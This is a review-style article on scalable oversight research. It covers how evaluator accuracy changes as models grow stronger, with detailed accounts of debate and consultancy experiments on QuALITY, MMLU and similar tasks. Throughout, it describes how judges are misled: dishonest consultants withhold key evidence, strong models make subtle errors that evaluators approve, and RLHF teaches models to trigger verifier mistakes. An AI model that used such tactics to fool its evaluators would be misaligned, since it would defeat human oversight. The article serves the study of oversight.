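# Evidence that stronger AI models improve evaluator accuracy

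## How a stronger model could help or hurt its evaluator, and how accuracy is measured

An evaluator is a person or another model that reads a large language model's output and decides whether it is correct or good. Developers use evaluators' judgments to decide which answers a product shows, which of two models to release and, during training, what a model learns to produce. The best-known training method that uses these judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, developers usually fit a second model (a reward model) to those ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to earn higher ratings.

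RLHF rewards answers that evaluators approve of, and evaluators can approve of wrong answers. When a wrong answer earns a high rating, training pushes the model towards more answers like it, so ratings rise without users getting more help. Evaluator accuracy, the share of the evaluator's verdicts that agree with a trusted reference answer, therefore affects how the model answers later questions.

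Human raters sometimes approve flawed answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ran a fault-finding model over ChatGPT training answers that a first human rater had marked "flawless". When the model reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the model's comments in view, and in 24% of those cases the reviewer lowered the rating substantially. When a second rater reviewed "flawless" answers without such comments, only 6% were marked down as much. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the model had flagged, but a fair number of approvals did not hold up on review.

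The harm such errors do in training depends on their type. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on training with imperfect automatic verifiers, concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that the model can learn to trigger cause learning to plateau or collapse. An evaluator that reliably approves a wrong answer is making the second type of error. In the training experiments discussed later, RLHF raised the share of wrong answers that human evaluators approved.

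### Two opposing effects of capability

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, so the evaluator has fewer to find, but those that remain tend to be harder to see. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) base Google DeepMind's safety plans on the assumption that supervision gets harder as the capability gap widens. This gap is how much better the model is at the task than its evaluator.

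In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. Each model then judged solutions from all 15 without seeing the reference answers. When the solver was stronger, evaluators accepted correct solutions slightly more often but rejected wrong ones much less often. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from the small model Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B.

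The study partly controls for the possibility that strong models' errors are harder to catch only because they occur on harder problems. The rates come only from problems that every solver got wrong at least once, and difficulty by itself showed no consistent link with how often evaluators caught a wrong solution. The errors themselves seem to be the cause. Weak models contradicted themselves or made mistakes that were visible on the surface, while strong models made an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reasoned consistently from it, so the finished solution looked sound. However, all the evaluators were models, and modest ones by 2026 standards, and every problem had a single checkable answer. People judging open-ended work may behave differently.

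A stronger model can also help its evaluator, because it knows more, can explain more, and can find faults that a person would miss. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but if a second model points to a flaw in a few lines, they only have to judge those lines. McAleese and colleagues found that larger fault-finding models missed fewer of the bugs that people had planted in code, which is some evidence that this kind of help improves with capability. But better explanations are also more persuasive, even when they are mistaken. Shah and colleagues warn of over-reliance, in which the evaluator accepts the model's advice when it is wrong.

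Which effect wins depends on what has become stronger:

- **The model under evaluation.** If it improves while the evaluator's help stays the same, the evaluator faces subtler errors with nothing to set against them. Zhou and colleagues studied this case.
- **The adviser.** If it improves while the outputs under review stay the same, the evaluator gets better criticism of errors that are no harder than before. The comparison of larger and smaller fault-finders by McAleese and colleagues comes close to this.
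- **Both at once.** This is the usual situation in practice, because the best adviser a developer has is often the very model under evaluation, or a close relative of it.

Any accuracy the evaluator gains from improving only the adviser may shrink or vanish when an equally improved model writes the answers under review. Evidence about overseeing future systems therefore has to come mostly from experiments that improve both the adviser and the model under review.

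How much the evaluator's own ability helps depends on the task. Zhou and colleagues found that better problem-solvers generally made better evaluators, but the gains soon levelled off on hard mathematics problems. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports how a checking model's lead in ability over the model it checked correlated with its success at telling right answers from wrong. The lead made no clear difference on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (a correlation of 0.12), but it did help on the open-ended trivia questions of TriviaQA (0.63).

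### Debate, consultancy and critique

In a debate, two models argue before the evaluator, usually for opposing answers, and the evaluator (called the judge in this literature) picks one. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018. If one debater makes a subtle false claim, the other has the skill and the incentive to expose it, and the judge only has to follow the rebuttal.

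In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge may question the model. Experimenters often assign the answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half of the time. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe this setup as simulating the worst case for RLHF, in which human feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. They also tested open consultancy, where the model chooses which answer to argue for, which is closer to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy.

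A critique is a list of faults in an output that a model, called the critic, writes for the evaluator. The critic may be the model that wrote the output or a separate one. A critique can help the evaluator catch bad work, but critics sometimes report faults that do not exist, which can lead the evaluator to reject good work.

### Why accuracy alone is not enough

An evaluator can go wrong by approving a wrong output or by rejecting a right one, and a single accuracy figure mixes the two. Two further measures separate them. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator approves, so it equals one minus the catch rate. If the model is right with probability *p*, the evaluator accepts right outputs at rate *a*, and the catch rate is *c*, then

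accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *c*.

The formula contains *p*, which has nothing to do with the evaluator. Accuracy can rise just because the model got better.

Suppose a weak model is right 60% of the time, and its evaluator accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 70% of the wrong ones. The evaluator's accuracy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 82%. Now suppose a stronger model replaces the weak one and is right 90% of the time. The evaluator accepts 95% of the stronger model's right answers but rejects only 40% of its wrong ones. The evaluator's accuracy is now 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 89.5%.

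| | Weak model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answers that are right | 60% | 90% |
| Right answers accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 60% |
| Evaluator accuracy | 82% | 89.5% |
| Accuracy from accepting everything | 60% | 90% |

Accuracy has gone up by 7.5 points. If the evaluator had still accepted 90% of right answers and caught 70% of wrong ones, accuracy would have reached 88%, so 6 of those points come from the model being right more often. The other 1.5 points come from the evaluator approving answers more readily. It now accepts a larger share of the right answers, which are common, and also of the wrong ones, which are rare.

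Accepting all of the stronger model's answers would score 90%, slightly better than the evaluator does. This score is the deference baseline, and it always equals *p*. To beat it, the evaluator must reject more wrong answers than right ones. Out of every hundred answers, it rejected 28 wrong and 6 right ones with the weak model, and 4 wrong and 4.5 right ones with the stronger model.

The evaluator is still of some use with the stronger model. About 93% of the answers it approves are right, compared with 90% without the filter, and someone who minds a wrong approval far more than a wrong rejection would still want the check. But the filter helped the weaker model much more, raising the share of right answers from 60% to about 82%. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern with real models. Filtering by an evaluator helped weak-to-medium solvers most, and for strong solvers it raised the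 share of right answers by at most 10 percentage points.

One remedy is to average the acceptance rate for right answers and the catch rate, so that right and wrong answers count equally however common each is. Zhou and colleagues report this average, called balanced accuracy. In the invented example, it falls from 80% to 67.5%. The catch rate alone is not enough, because an evaluator that rejects every answer would have a perfect catch rate.

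An evaluator's measured accuracy also depends on which model made the errors it is tested on. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats the false positive rate as varying from error to error, and argues that researchers must measure it on the mistakes the evaluated model actually makes. An evaluator can do well on planted errors, or on errors taken from other models, and still miss the ones that model tends to produce. The model's outputs also keep changing during training. *Checking the Checkers* cautions that a fixed set of outputs may understate how often a model in training finds answers that fool its evaluator, although nobody has yet measured this directly.

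### Three tests for the evidence

Scalable oversight is research on how a weaker evaluator can supervise a stronger model. A method in this field faces three tests.

The unaided baseline is the evaluator's accuracy without help from a stronger model. A method that scores below this baseline makes the evaluator less accurate. Kenton and colleagues measured it by having the judge model answer each question directly. When the debaters have a source text that the judge cannot see, this baseline is low, because the unaided judge may be little better than guessing.

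**Does help beat the deference baseline?** Plenty of methods can make people more accurate than they are alone without making them more accurate than if they had copied the model's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four two-option questions each, on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after discussing the questions with a language model. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's own direct answers, because the experimenters had chosen the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of each person's four. The conversation helped people mainly by moving them towards the model's view.

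A team can beat both baselines without evaluating the model's answers well. If people know some answers that the model does not, they can give those themselves and defer to the model on the rest. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this explains part of an earlier positive result, and they expect the advantage to shrink as models' knowledge grows.

Kenton and colleagues say a key objective of scalable oversight is for the judge's accuracy to rise as the model being judged gets stronger. This test bears most directly on a widening capability gap, but as the worked example shows, accuracy can rise with *p* while evaluation gets worse. Experiments that assign the answers avoid this problem. When one debater always defends the right answer and the other the wrong one, or a consultant argues for the wrong answer in exactly half of the cases, a stronger model cannot raise the judge's score by being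 right more often. However, a judge who believed every randomly assigned consultant would be right only half of the time, which is too easy to beat. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. A more demanding baseline is the stronger model's accuracy when it answers for itself.

An experiment can also mislead if the difficulty of its questions stays fixed while the models improve. It then leaves out part of what makes oversight hard, because people will give stronger models harder work. Recchia and colleagues therefore want researchers to make the problems harder as the models become more capable.

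## Debate experiments in which the judge cannot see the source text

QuALITY is a dataset of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Researchers can use it to make debaters better informed than the judge, simply by showing the story only to the debaters. General knowledge helps little with questions about invented characters and plots, so the judge has to rely on what the debaters write.

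### Arguments that added nothing to quotations

The earliest debate experiments on QuALITY let judges look at the story, but only briefly. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read the stories and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with up to three short quotations from the story. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had defended, whether or not it was correct.

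The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds per question. In one condition they had only the story, in another they also had the quotations, and in a third they had the quotations and the arguments. They were most accurate with the story and the quotations, and least accurate with the story alone. Adding the arguments did not clearly improve accuracy.

The writers had worked independently, so nobody had pointed out the weak spots in the misleading arguments. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added that step by having ten writers produce rebuttals. Sixteen judges, picked for their accuracy in a pilot, now had up to five minutes for each judgment. They chose the right answer 74.8% of the time with the story and the quotations, 72.8% when the arguments were added, and 72.2% when the rebuttals were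 added too. Judges could abstain, and did so in 7% to 8% of cases. The differences were small enough to be due to chance. A second scoring rule, which favored abstaining unless the judge was at least 75% sure, showed no benefit either.

These experiments measured what arguments add to well-chosen quotations, and the judges could also look things up themselves, so they may have had little need of the arguments. But an experiment with model debaters, in which the judges could not see the story, also found that quotations helped and the prose around them did not.

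### Debates between people, and between copies of GPT-4

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) did not let the judge see the story at all. Nineteen people served as both debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. The questions were hard enough that most readers with 45 seconds to look at the story had got them wrong, though every reader with unlimited time had got them right. The debaters defended the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

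In each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of exact quotation, which the software highlighted so the judge knew it was genuine. The judge could question the debaters, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. Judges scored more for putting a high probability on the right answer and lost a few points for each extra round. Consultants, who defended randomly assigned answers, had twice as much space per turn.

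With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, a difference that was just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The debates were shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%), so the judges were not just piecing the plot together from excerpts. A claim that the other debater could not refute gave the judge some evidence, even without a supporting quotation.

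The team also ran both protocols with GPT-4 as the expert and human judges. Judges' accuracy did not differ detectably between debate (78%) and consultancy (80%). GPT-4 argued poorly. In debates, about 35% of the text it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters, and judges rated it much worse at answering its opponent.

Michael and colleagues treated the human experts as more skilled than GPT-4 and pointed out two opposite trends. When people replaced GPT-4, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate but fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. These consultancy results suggest that the trends differ because an unskilled liar gives the answer away, while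 a skilled one can mislead the judge unless someone else who has read the story is there to object.

The judges' mistakes fit this account. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, judges had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked helpful evidence. More skilled consultants should make the first problem worse, while more skilled debaters should reduce the second, although Michael and colleagues point out that more skill would also make the dishonest debater more dangerous.

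This is thin evidence of a trend, because there are only two levels of skill and each six-point change is well within what chance could produce with 76 to 154 sessions per condition. People also differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides skill in argument. The team began collecting consultancies and GPT-4 sessions months after the human debates had started, with a partly different group of participants, though human debate kept its advantage over human consultancy after a correction for who was judging.

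Debate helped the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues but not those in the study by Parrish and colleagues. Michael and colleagues suspect three reasons: their judges could not skim the story, could ask questions, and could always call for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure. Their study did not test these explanations separately.

### The same task with model debaters

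Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used language models for all the debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, which let them vary the debaters' skill in many small steps. They again hid QuALITY stories from the judge and offered the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

Each debate lasted three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. A consultant could write 300 words per round, so the judge read at most 900 words under either protocol. The two debaters had the same instructions apart from the answer they were to defend. A quote tool checked every passage that debaters marked as a quotation. It labeled the passage as verified for the judge if the words matched the story exactly, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and as unverified otherwise. The judge was told to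 trust only verified quotes.

In the main comparison, the debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the one most likely to persuade. In the human trial, 21 paid judges made 953 judgments on 47 questions. Khan and colleagues had selected these judges from a group of 30 without using the answer key, based on how often they agreed with one another and how well they explained their decisions.

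| Experts who had read the story | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | not measured | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Both kinds of judge were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. For human judges, the difference was clear when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and borderline when they could ask questions along the way (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make them more accurate in debates. Their confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy, though. In the debates they only read, excluding judgments made with less than 75% confidence left about two thirds of the questions, and they were right 94% of the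 time on those.

The advantage over no help is less certain. The gain is about 28 points, but the 60% accuracy for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions and is close to what guessing would produce.

GPT-4-Turbo answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story, more than either kind of judge achieved through debate. If people could trust the model to answer honestly, they would do better to ask it directly. Debate is meant for cases where they can't, and here it let people who had not read the story recover most of the model's accuracy.

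These results seem to conflict with those of Michael and colleagues, who found no benefit from debate with GPT-4. The choice of model does not explain the difference, because debate also beat consultancy in the first of Khan and colleagues' smaller human trials, which used the same long-context version of GPT-4 and did not select among arguments. Differences in prompts and rules may have contributed, as may chance. Michael and colleagues had only 87 debates and 76 consultancies with GPT-4, so the margin of error on the difference between the two is about 12 points either way. They could have missed a ten-point advantage like the one Khan and colleagues measured with people.

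### Why more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate

Khan and colleagues built 20 debater configurations of varying skill from four models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. They strengthened some of them in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the debater writes N versions of an argument, a scoring model that has not read the story rates how likely each is to persuade a judge, and the debater uses the top-rated version. In critique-and-refinement, a critic model that has read the story writes several criticisms of a draft, a scoring model picks the most helpful one, and the debater revises the draft in response. The choice of underlying model affected persuasiveness most, followed by best-of-N and then critique-and-refinement.

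The 20 configurations then met in a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Each configuration played four opponents, and each pair debated every question twice, swapping sides, so that nobody gained from drawing the easier answer. Khan and colleagues converted the win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. If two debaters have ratings *A* and *B*, the formula predicts that the debater rated *A* wins with probability

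1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*) / 400)).

A debater's overall rating measures only persuasiveness. It is based on how often the judge sided with the debater, whichever answer the debater was assigned to defend, so calculating it doesn't require an answer key. With the answer key, Khan and colleagues could also split it into separate ratings for defending the right answer and defending the wrong one.

The gap between those two ratings determines how accurate the judge should be. When two copies of the same model debate each other, the judge is right exactly when the copy defending the right answer wins. If the model's rating is *d* points higher on the right side than on the wrong side, then

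predicted accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d* / 400)).

With no gap, the predicted accuracy is 50%. For a 200-point advantage, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316 and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so the judge should be right about 76% of the time. Model judges also scored about 76% with the GPT-4-Turbo debaters. A 100-point advantage would give 64%, and a 300-point advantage would give 85%.

Greater persuasiveness therefore does not improve accuracy by itself. Suppose a model has a rating of 50 on the right side and −50 on the wrong side, an advantage of 100 points. If practice adds 100 points to both ratings, the advantage is unchanged and the judge's accuracy stays at 64%. If practice adds 150 points on the right side and 50 on the wrong side, the average gain is still 100 points, but the advantage doubles and accuracy rises to 76%.

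In the tournament, debaters with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer. Khan and colleagues then had each configuration debate a copy of itself on 400 new questions, and judge accuracy again rose with the debaters' overall rating. It also rose when Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo replaced GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, although these weaker judges made more mistakes at every level of debater skill. Accuracy rose less steeply when the base version of GPT-4, rather than the judge model, chose among the candidate arguments, so some of the improvement depends on tailoring arguments to the model that will judge them.

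This is appealing in practice because a developer could make debaters more persuasive on questions nobody knows the answer to, and the verdicts would also become more accurate. But researchers needed questions with known answers to find that greater persuasiveness helps the correct side more. On a new kind of question, the developer would have to assume the same holds.

Quotations are the most likely reason for the larger gains on the side defending the right answer. Within a family of models, stronger debaters used more verified quotes, used longer quotes, and invented fewer. A story usually contains clear support for the right answer, and a better debater is more likely to find it and show it to the judge. A debater defending the wrong answer can only look for passages that mislead out of context. Khan and colleagues read the debates that human judges got wrong and found that in 67% of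 them the honest debater had chosen its quotes badly, often missing one that would have settled the question.

Rebuttals seem to have mattered less. Model judges did best after one or two rounds. With more rounds, GPT-4-Turbo performed about the same and GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on rebuttals.

### Why more persuasive consultants had the opposite effect

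Khan and colleagues applied the same methods to consultants, and judges became less accurate as the consultants became more persuasive. Selecting the most persuasive arguments had helped the correct side more in debates, but it helped the incorrect side more in consultancies. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already taught the models to argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, which left more room for improvement on the false ones. The contrast is the best evidence in the study that having an opponent matters, because the same kind of selection applied to the same models raised judge accuracy in debates and lowered it in consultancies.

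Some of the decline in consultancy is bound to happen, however. Write *r* for the share of judges a consultant wins over when defending the right answer, and *w* for the share it wins over when defending the wrong one. Because each assignment occurs half of the time,

consultant's win rate = (*r* + *w*) / 2

judge's accuracy = (*r* + 1 − *w*) / 2.

When a consultant is equally likely to be assigned the right or wrong answer, one that persuades judges 80% of the time must persuade them at least 60% of the time when it is wrong, even if it always succeeds when it is right. Judge accuracy then cannot exceed 70%. Debate has no such ceiling, because one debater's win is always the other's loss, and the honest debater could win every time. The drop in accuracy under consultancy therefore partly results from assigning answers at random. In open consultancy, where the consultant chooses its answer,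 a model that was usually right could become more persuasive without making its judge less accurate.

Khan and colleagues' human judges had the same trouble with consultants as the judges in the study by Michael and colleagues. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, they could not get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. If a consultant offers no evidence against its own position, the judge cannot tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

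### Whether the trend holds for human judges

The evidence that accuracy rises with debaters' persuasiveness comes from language model judges, although the paper's title could be read as a claim about human judges. The tournament, the 20 ratings and the slope of accuracy against rating are all based on the models' verdicts, and the curve for consultants comes from GPT-4-Turbo.

People judged only a few of the configurations. The main trial used GPT-4-Turbo debaters. In an extra experiment with 32 questions and 519 judgments, Khan and colleagues had people judge debates by two weaker debaters, versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Consistent with the direction of the trend, people were less accurate with each of these than with any GPT-4 debater in the other trials, where their accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% when they only read the debates.

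The results with human judges do not confirm the trend's shape. Ratings from model judges were 141 for the GPT-4-Turbo debater, 79 for the Claude debater and −60 for the GPT-3.5 debater. People did about equally well with Claude and GPT-3.5, despite the 139-point gap, and clearly better with GPT-4-Turbo, which was only 62 points above Claude. Khan and colleagues conclude that different things persuade people and models. The extra experiment also used different questions from the main trial, so some of the drop could reflect their difficulty. The results are evidence that people judge better with good debaters than with poor ones, but they do not establish how accuracy varies with persuasiveness.

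### How much of the gain is a matter of finding evidence

Much of the judge's accuracy in these debates comes from the quote tool. Khan and colleagues tested this by running debates in which the debaters could use only quotes, only arguments, or both. A GPT-4-Turbo judge was least accurate with arguments alone, because debaters on the wrong side found it easier to lie. It was most accurate with quotes alone, because adding arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiments because people find transcripts that include them more natural to read.

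Parrish and colleagues had found much the same with human writers and judges. Quotations helped the judges, but adding arguments did not help further. These results suggest that a debate about a hidden text works largely as a search, in which two readers with opposite aims together tend to find the passages that settle the question. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) interpret this work similarly in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They note that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, and infer that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

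Researchers disagree about hiding the text from the judge. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), whose debaters also argue about QuALITY stories, defends the design on the ground that it makes the judge decide purely on the quality of the arguments. That defence is hard to reconcile with a judge who does better without the arguments. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) repeats the criticism that verified quotes and the debaters' privileged access to the text limit how far such experiments can test the benefits that theory predicts for debate.

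Many real questions depend on documents that an evaluator has no time to read, and debaters can help by finding the relevant evidence. This requires a source that both sides accept and a tool that checks quotations against it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without such a tool, a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not tell. Even with the tool, model judges gave unverified quotes as much weight as verified ones until the researchers rewrote the judges' instructions.

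The stories are also short, at roughly 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words). A few quotations can usually settle a question about a story, but a scientific dispute may draw on hundreds of papers. Michael and colleagues raise a harder case, in which an expert has learned something from a very large number of examples and cannot point to any one passage that proves it.

### A gap in access, with debaters that were poor liars

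In these experiments the debaters know more than the judge because they have read a text the judge has not, but they are not necessarily better at reasoning. The main tournament judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was the same model as the strongest debaters and more capable than the others, so stronger debaters came closer to the judge's ability without exceeding it. Human judges, too, could presumably have followed any argument about these stories if they had been allowed to read them.

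The tournament shows what happens when debaters who know more than the judge become more skilled. It gives much less information about a judge who reads all the evidence but still cannot follow the reasoning. The runs with GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge come closest to that situation, and accuracy in those runs still rose with debater skill, but from a lower level. Khan and colleagues also tried debates without a hidden text, using GPT-4 debaters and the weaker Claude 2 as judge, and found no improvement. Later studies of that setting have had mixed results.

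A weak judge may also do better with a different format. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two models try to resolve their disagreement step by step and reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advising models, the collaborative procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges and lost to it by about 3% for stronger ones. The proposed explanation is that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed chain of steps than to judge between two sophisticated opponents. The result holds for only one of the two pairs of advisers, since judge ability made no significant difference with the other.

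The remaining reason for caution is that the debaters were 2023 models whose RLHF training had made them less likely to argue for falsehoods. Khan and colleagues report that models assigned the wrong side would often concede, even when explicitly told not to. Each concession gives the judge the right answer and makes debate look more effective than it is. The researchers tried to prevent this by choosing wrong answers that the story seemed to support, rewriting the prompts repeatedly, and judging each prompt by how persuasive it made the debaters rather than how accurate it made the judge.

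They could reduce the problem but could not rule out that the models still argued half-heartedly for the wrong answer. If the models did, the right side's advantage partly reflects their training and not an inherent difficulty of lying, and models that lie more willingly could shrink it. Selecting among 16 drafts also puts less pressure on a model than training it by self-play to win debates. Michael and colleagues had the same worry about their human debaters, who may have given up too easily or missed dishonest strategies that a more determined opponent would find. Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with models that set out to deceive.

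## Debate experiments in which the judge sees the whole problem

A judge can see the whole of a mathematics question or programming task and still lack the skill to solve it. Debaters have to help by making the reasoning easier to follow or showing where a solution goes wrong, because there is no hidden text to quote. A tool that verifies quotes therefore cannot confirm that they are right. The judge's accuracy without debate is also harder to improve on, because the judge can attempt the problem alone.

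Kenton and colleagues argue that debate experiments need this kind of gap, because future AI systems will probably surpass people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge as well as in access to information.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues compared debate, consultancy and unaided answering on 128 two-option questions from each of nine sets. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five others had no hidden text and covered general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), school mathematics (GSM8K), formal logic (PrOntoQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The ninth, MMMU, paired questions with images that the judge could also see.

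Copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated for three rounds, each time using the most persuasive of four drafts. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three kinds of task, although according to an appendix to the paper, the difference was not statistically clear on the one image task. When the debaters had an article the judge could not see, every judge except Gemma 7B was also more accurate with debate than with no help. The results below compare debate with no help on the five sets that had no hidden text and no images.

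| Judge | Ability compared with the debaters | Debate compared with no help |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Much weaker | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Weaker | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Weaker | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Same model | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle rows the most informative because they think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. The middle rows indicate a small benefit or none, and a single p-value of 0.037 among four judges is weak evidence. On the image questions, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, its accuracy with debate did not differ clearly from its accuracy with no help either. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker called the results without a hidden text "a little bit disappointing".

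Changing the debate format hardly helped judges, who did about as well after one round as after three, and about as well when debaters used their first draft. Asking judges to reason step by step either made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this led weak judges to rely on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

The judges' mistakes also differed from those in the hidden-text experiments, where the honest debater had often failed to present the decisive passage. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that their best judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The errors in the 12 TruthfulQA debates had more varied causes, and half of those debates were about ambiguous questions.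 Better debaters would not have fixed most of the errors on the logic problems, because the judge had already been given the right argument.

### When the model chooses its own answer

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy by selecting the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the model's preferred answer, the one it gave when asked directly. Open debate adds a second copy of the model, which has to argue against that answer. The preferred answer was right 88% of the time on the hidden-text tasks, 84% on the text-only tasks without hidden text, and 71% on the image task.

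Judges in open consultancy mostly agreed with the consultant, whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent was present, they accepted right answers somewhat less often but rejected wrong ones far more often.

This did not make open debate more accurate overall. Open consultancy gave higher accuracy on the hidden-text tasks. On the others, the two formats were about equal for the best judge, and open debate was worse for weaker judges. This is because wrong answers were rare. If a model is right 84% of the time, a one-percentage-point drop in the share of right answers the judge accepts cancels out a 5.25-point rise in the share of wrong answers it catches (0.84 ÷ 0.16). A developer using the verdicts for training might still prefer open debate for its higher catch rate.

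### A weaker trend with debater skill

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive, as Khan and colleagues had found when the judge could not see the story. They rated five debaters by Elo: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5, and Gemini Pro 1.5 choosing the best of four drafts. The ratings came from 512 one-round pairings drawn equally from the datasets, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge.

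On the hidden-text tasks, higher-rated debaters made the judge more accurate. On the other text tasks, the debaters' ratings were closer together and judge accuracy varied less. Defending the right answer was usually easier than defending a wrong one, but on these tasks that advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's overall rating. Judge accuracy depends on that advantage, as the Elo arithmetic for Khan and colleagues' tournament showed, so accuracy does not rise with debater rating unless the advantage does.

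None of the debaters was more capable than the judge, so this experiment does not test the effect of a widening capability gap. Kenton and colleagues found roughly similar results with the weaker Gemini Pro 1.0 as judge. They describe the overall effect of debater skill as positive but small.

### Training the judge to use debates

Developers train models mostly to answer questions, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that this puts judging a debate at a disadvantage compared with answering directly. They proposed training models to judge debates. *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* reports an experiment that did this using MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options. Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the most plausible wrong option to set against the right one.

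The experimenters trained each judge on 500 debates with the correct answers attached. They also trained a "blind" copy of the judge on the same questions and answers without the debates, so that practice on MMLU-Pro alone would not give the debate judge an advantage. They then tested both on 1,000 questions.

| Condition | GPT-3.5 judge | GPT-4o mini judge |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 69.20% | 73.00% |
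| Debate between copies of GPT-4o | 73.15% | 79.25% |
| The same, using the best of four drafts | 75.20% | 79.75% |

Debates between copies of GPT-3.5 raised a GPT-3.5 judge's accuracy by only half a point, to 69.75%. With GPT-4o debaters, a GPT-3.5 judge gained about four points, or six when the debaters chose among drafts. The debaters became stronger while the questions stayed the same, which is the easier situation for an evaluator.

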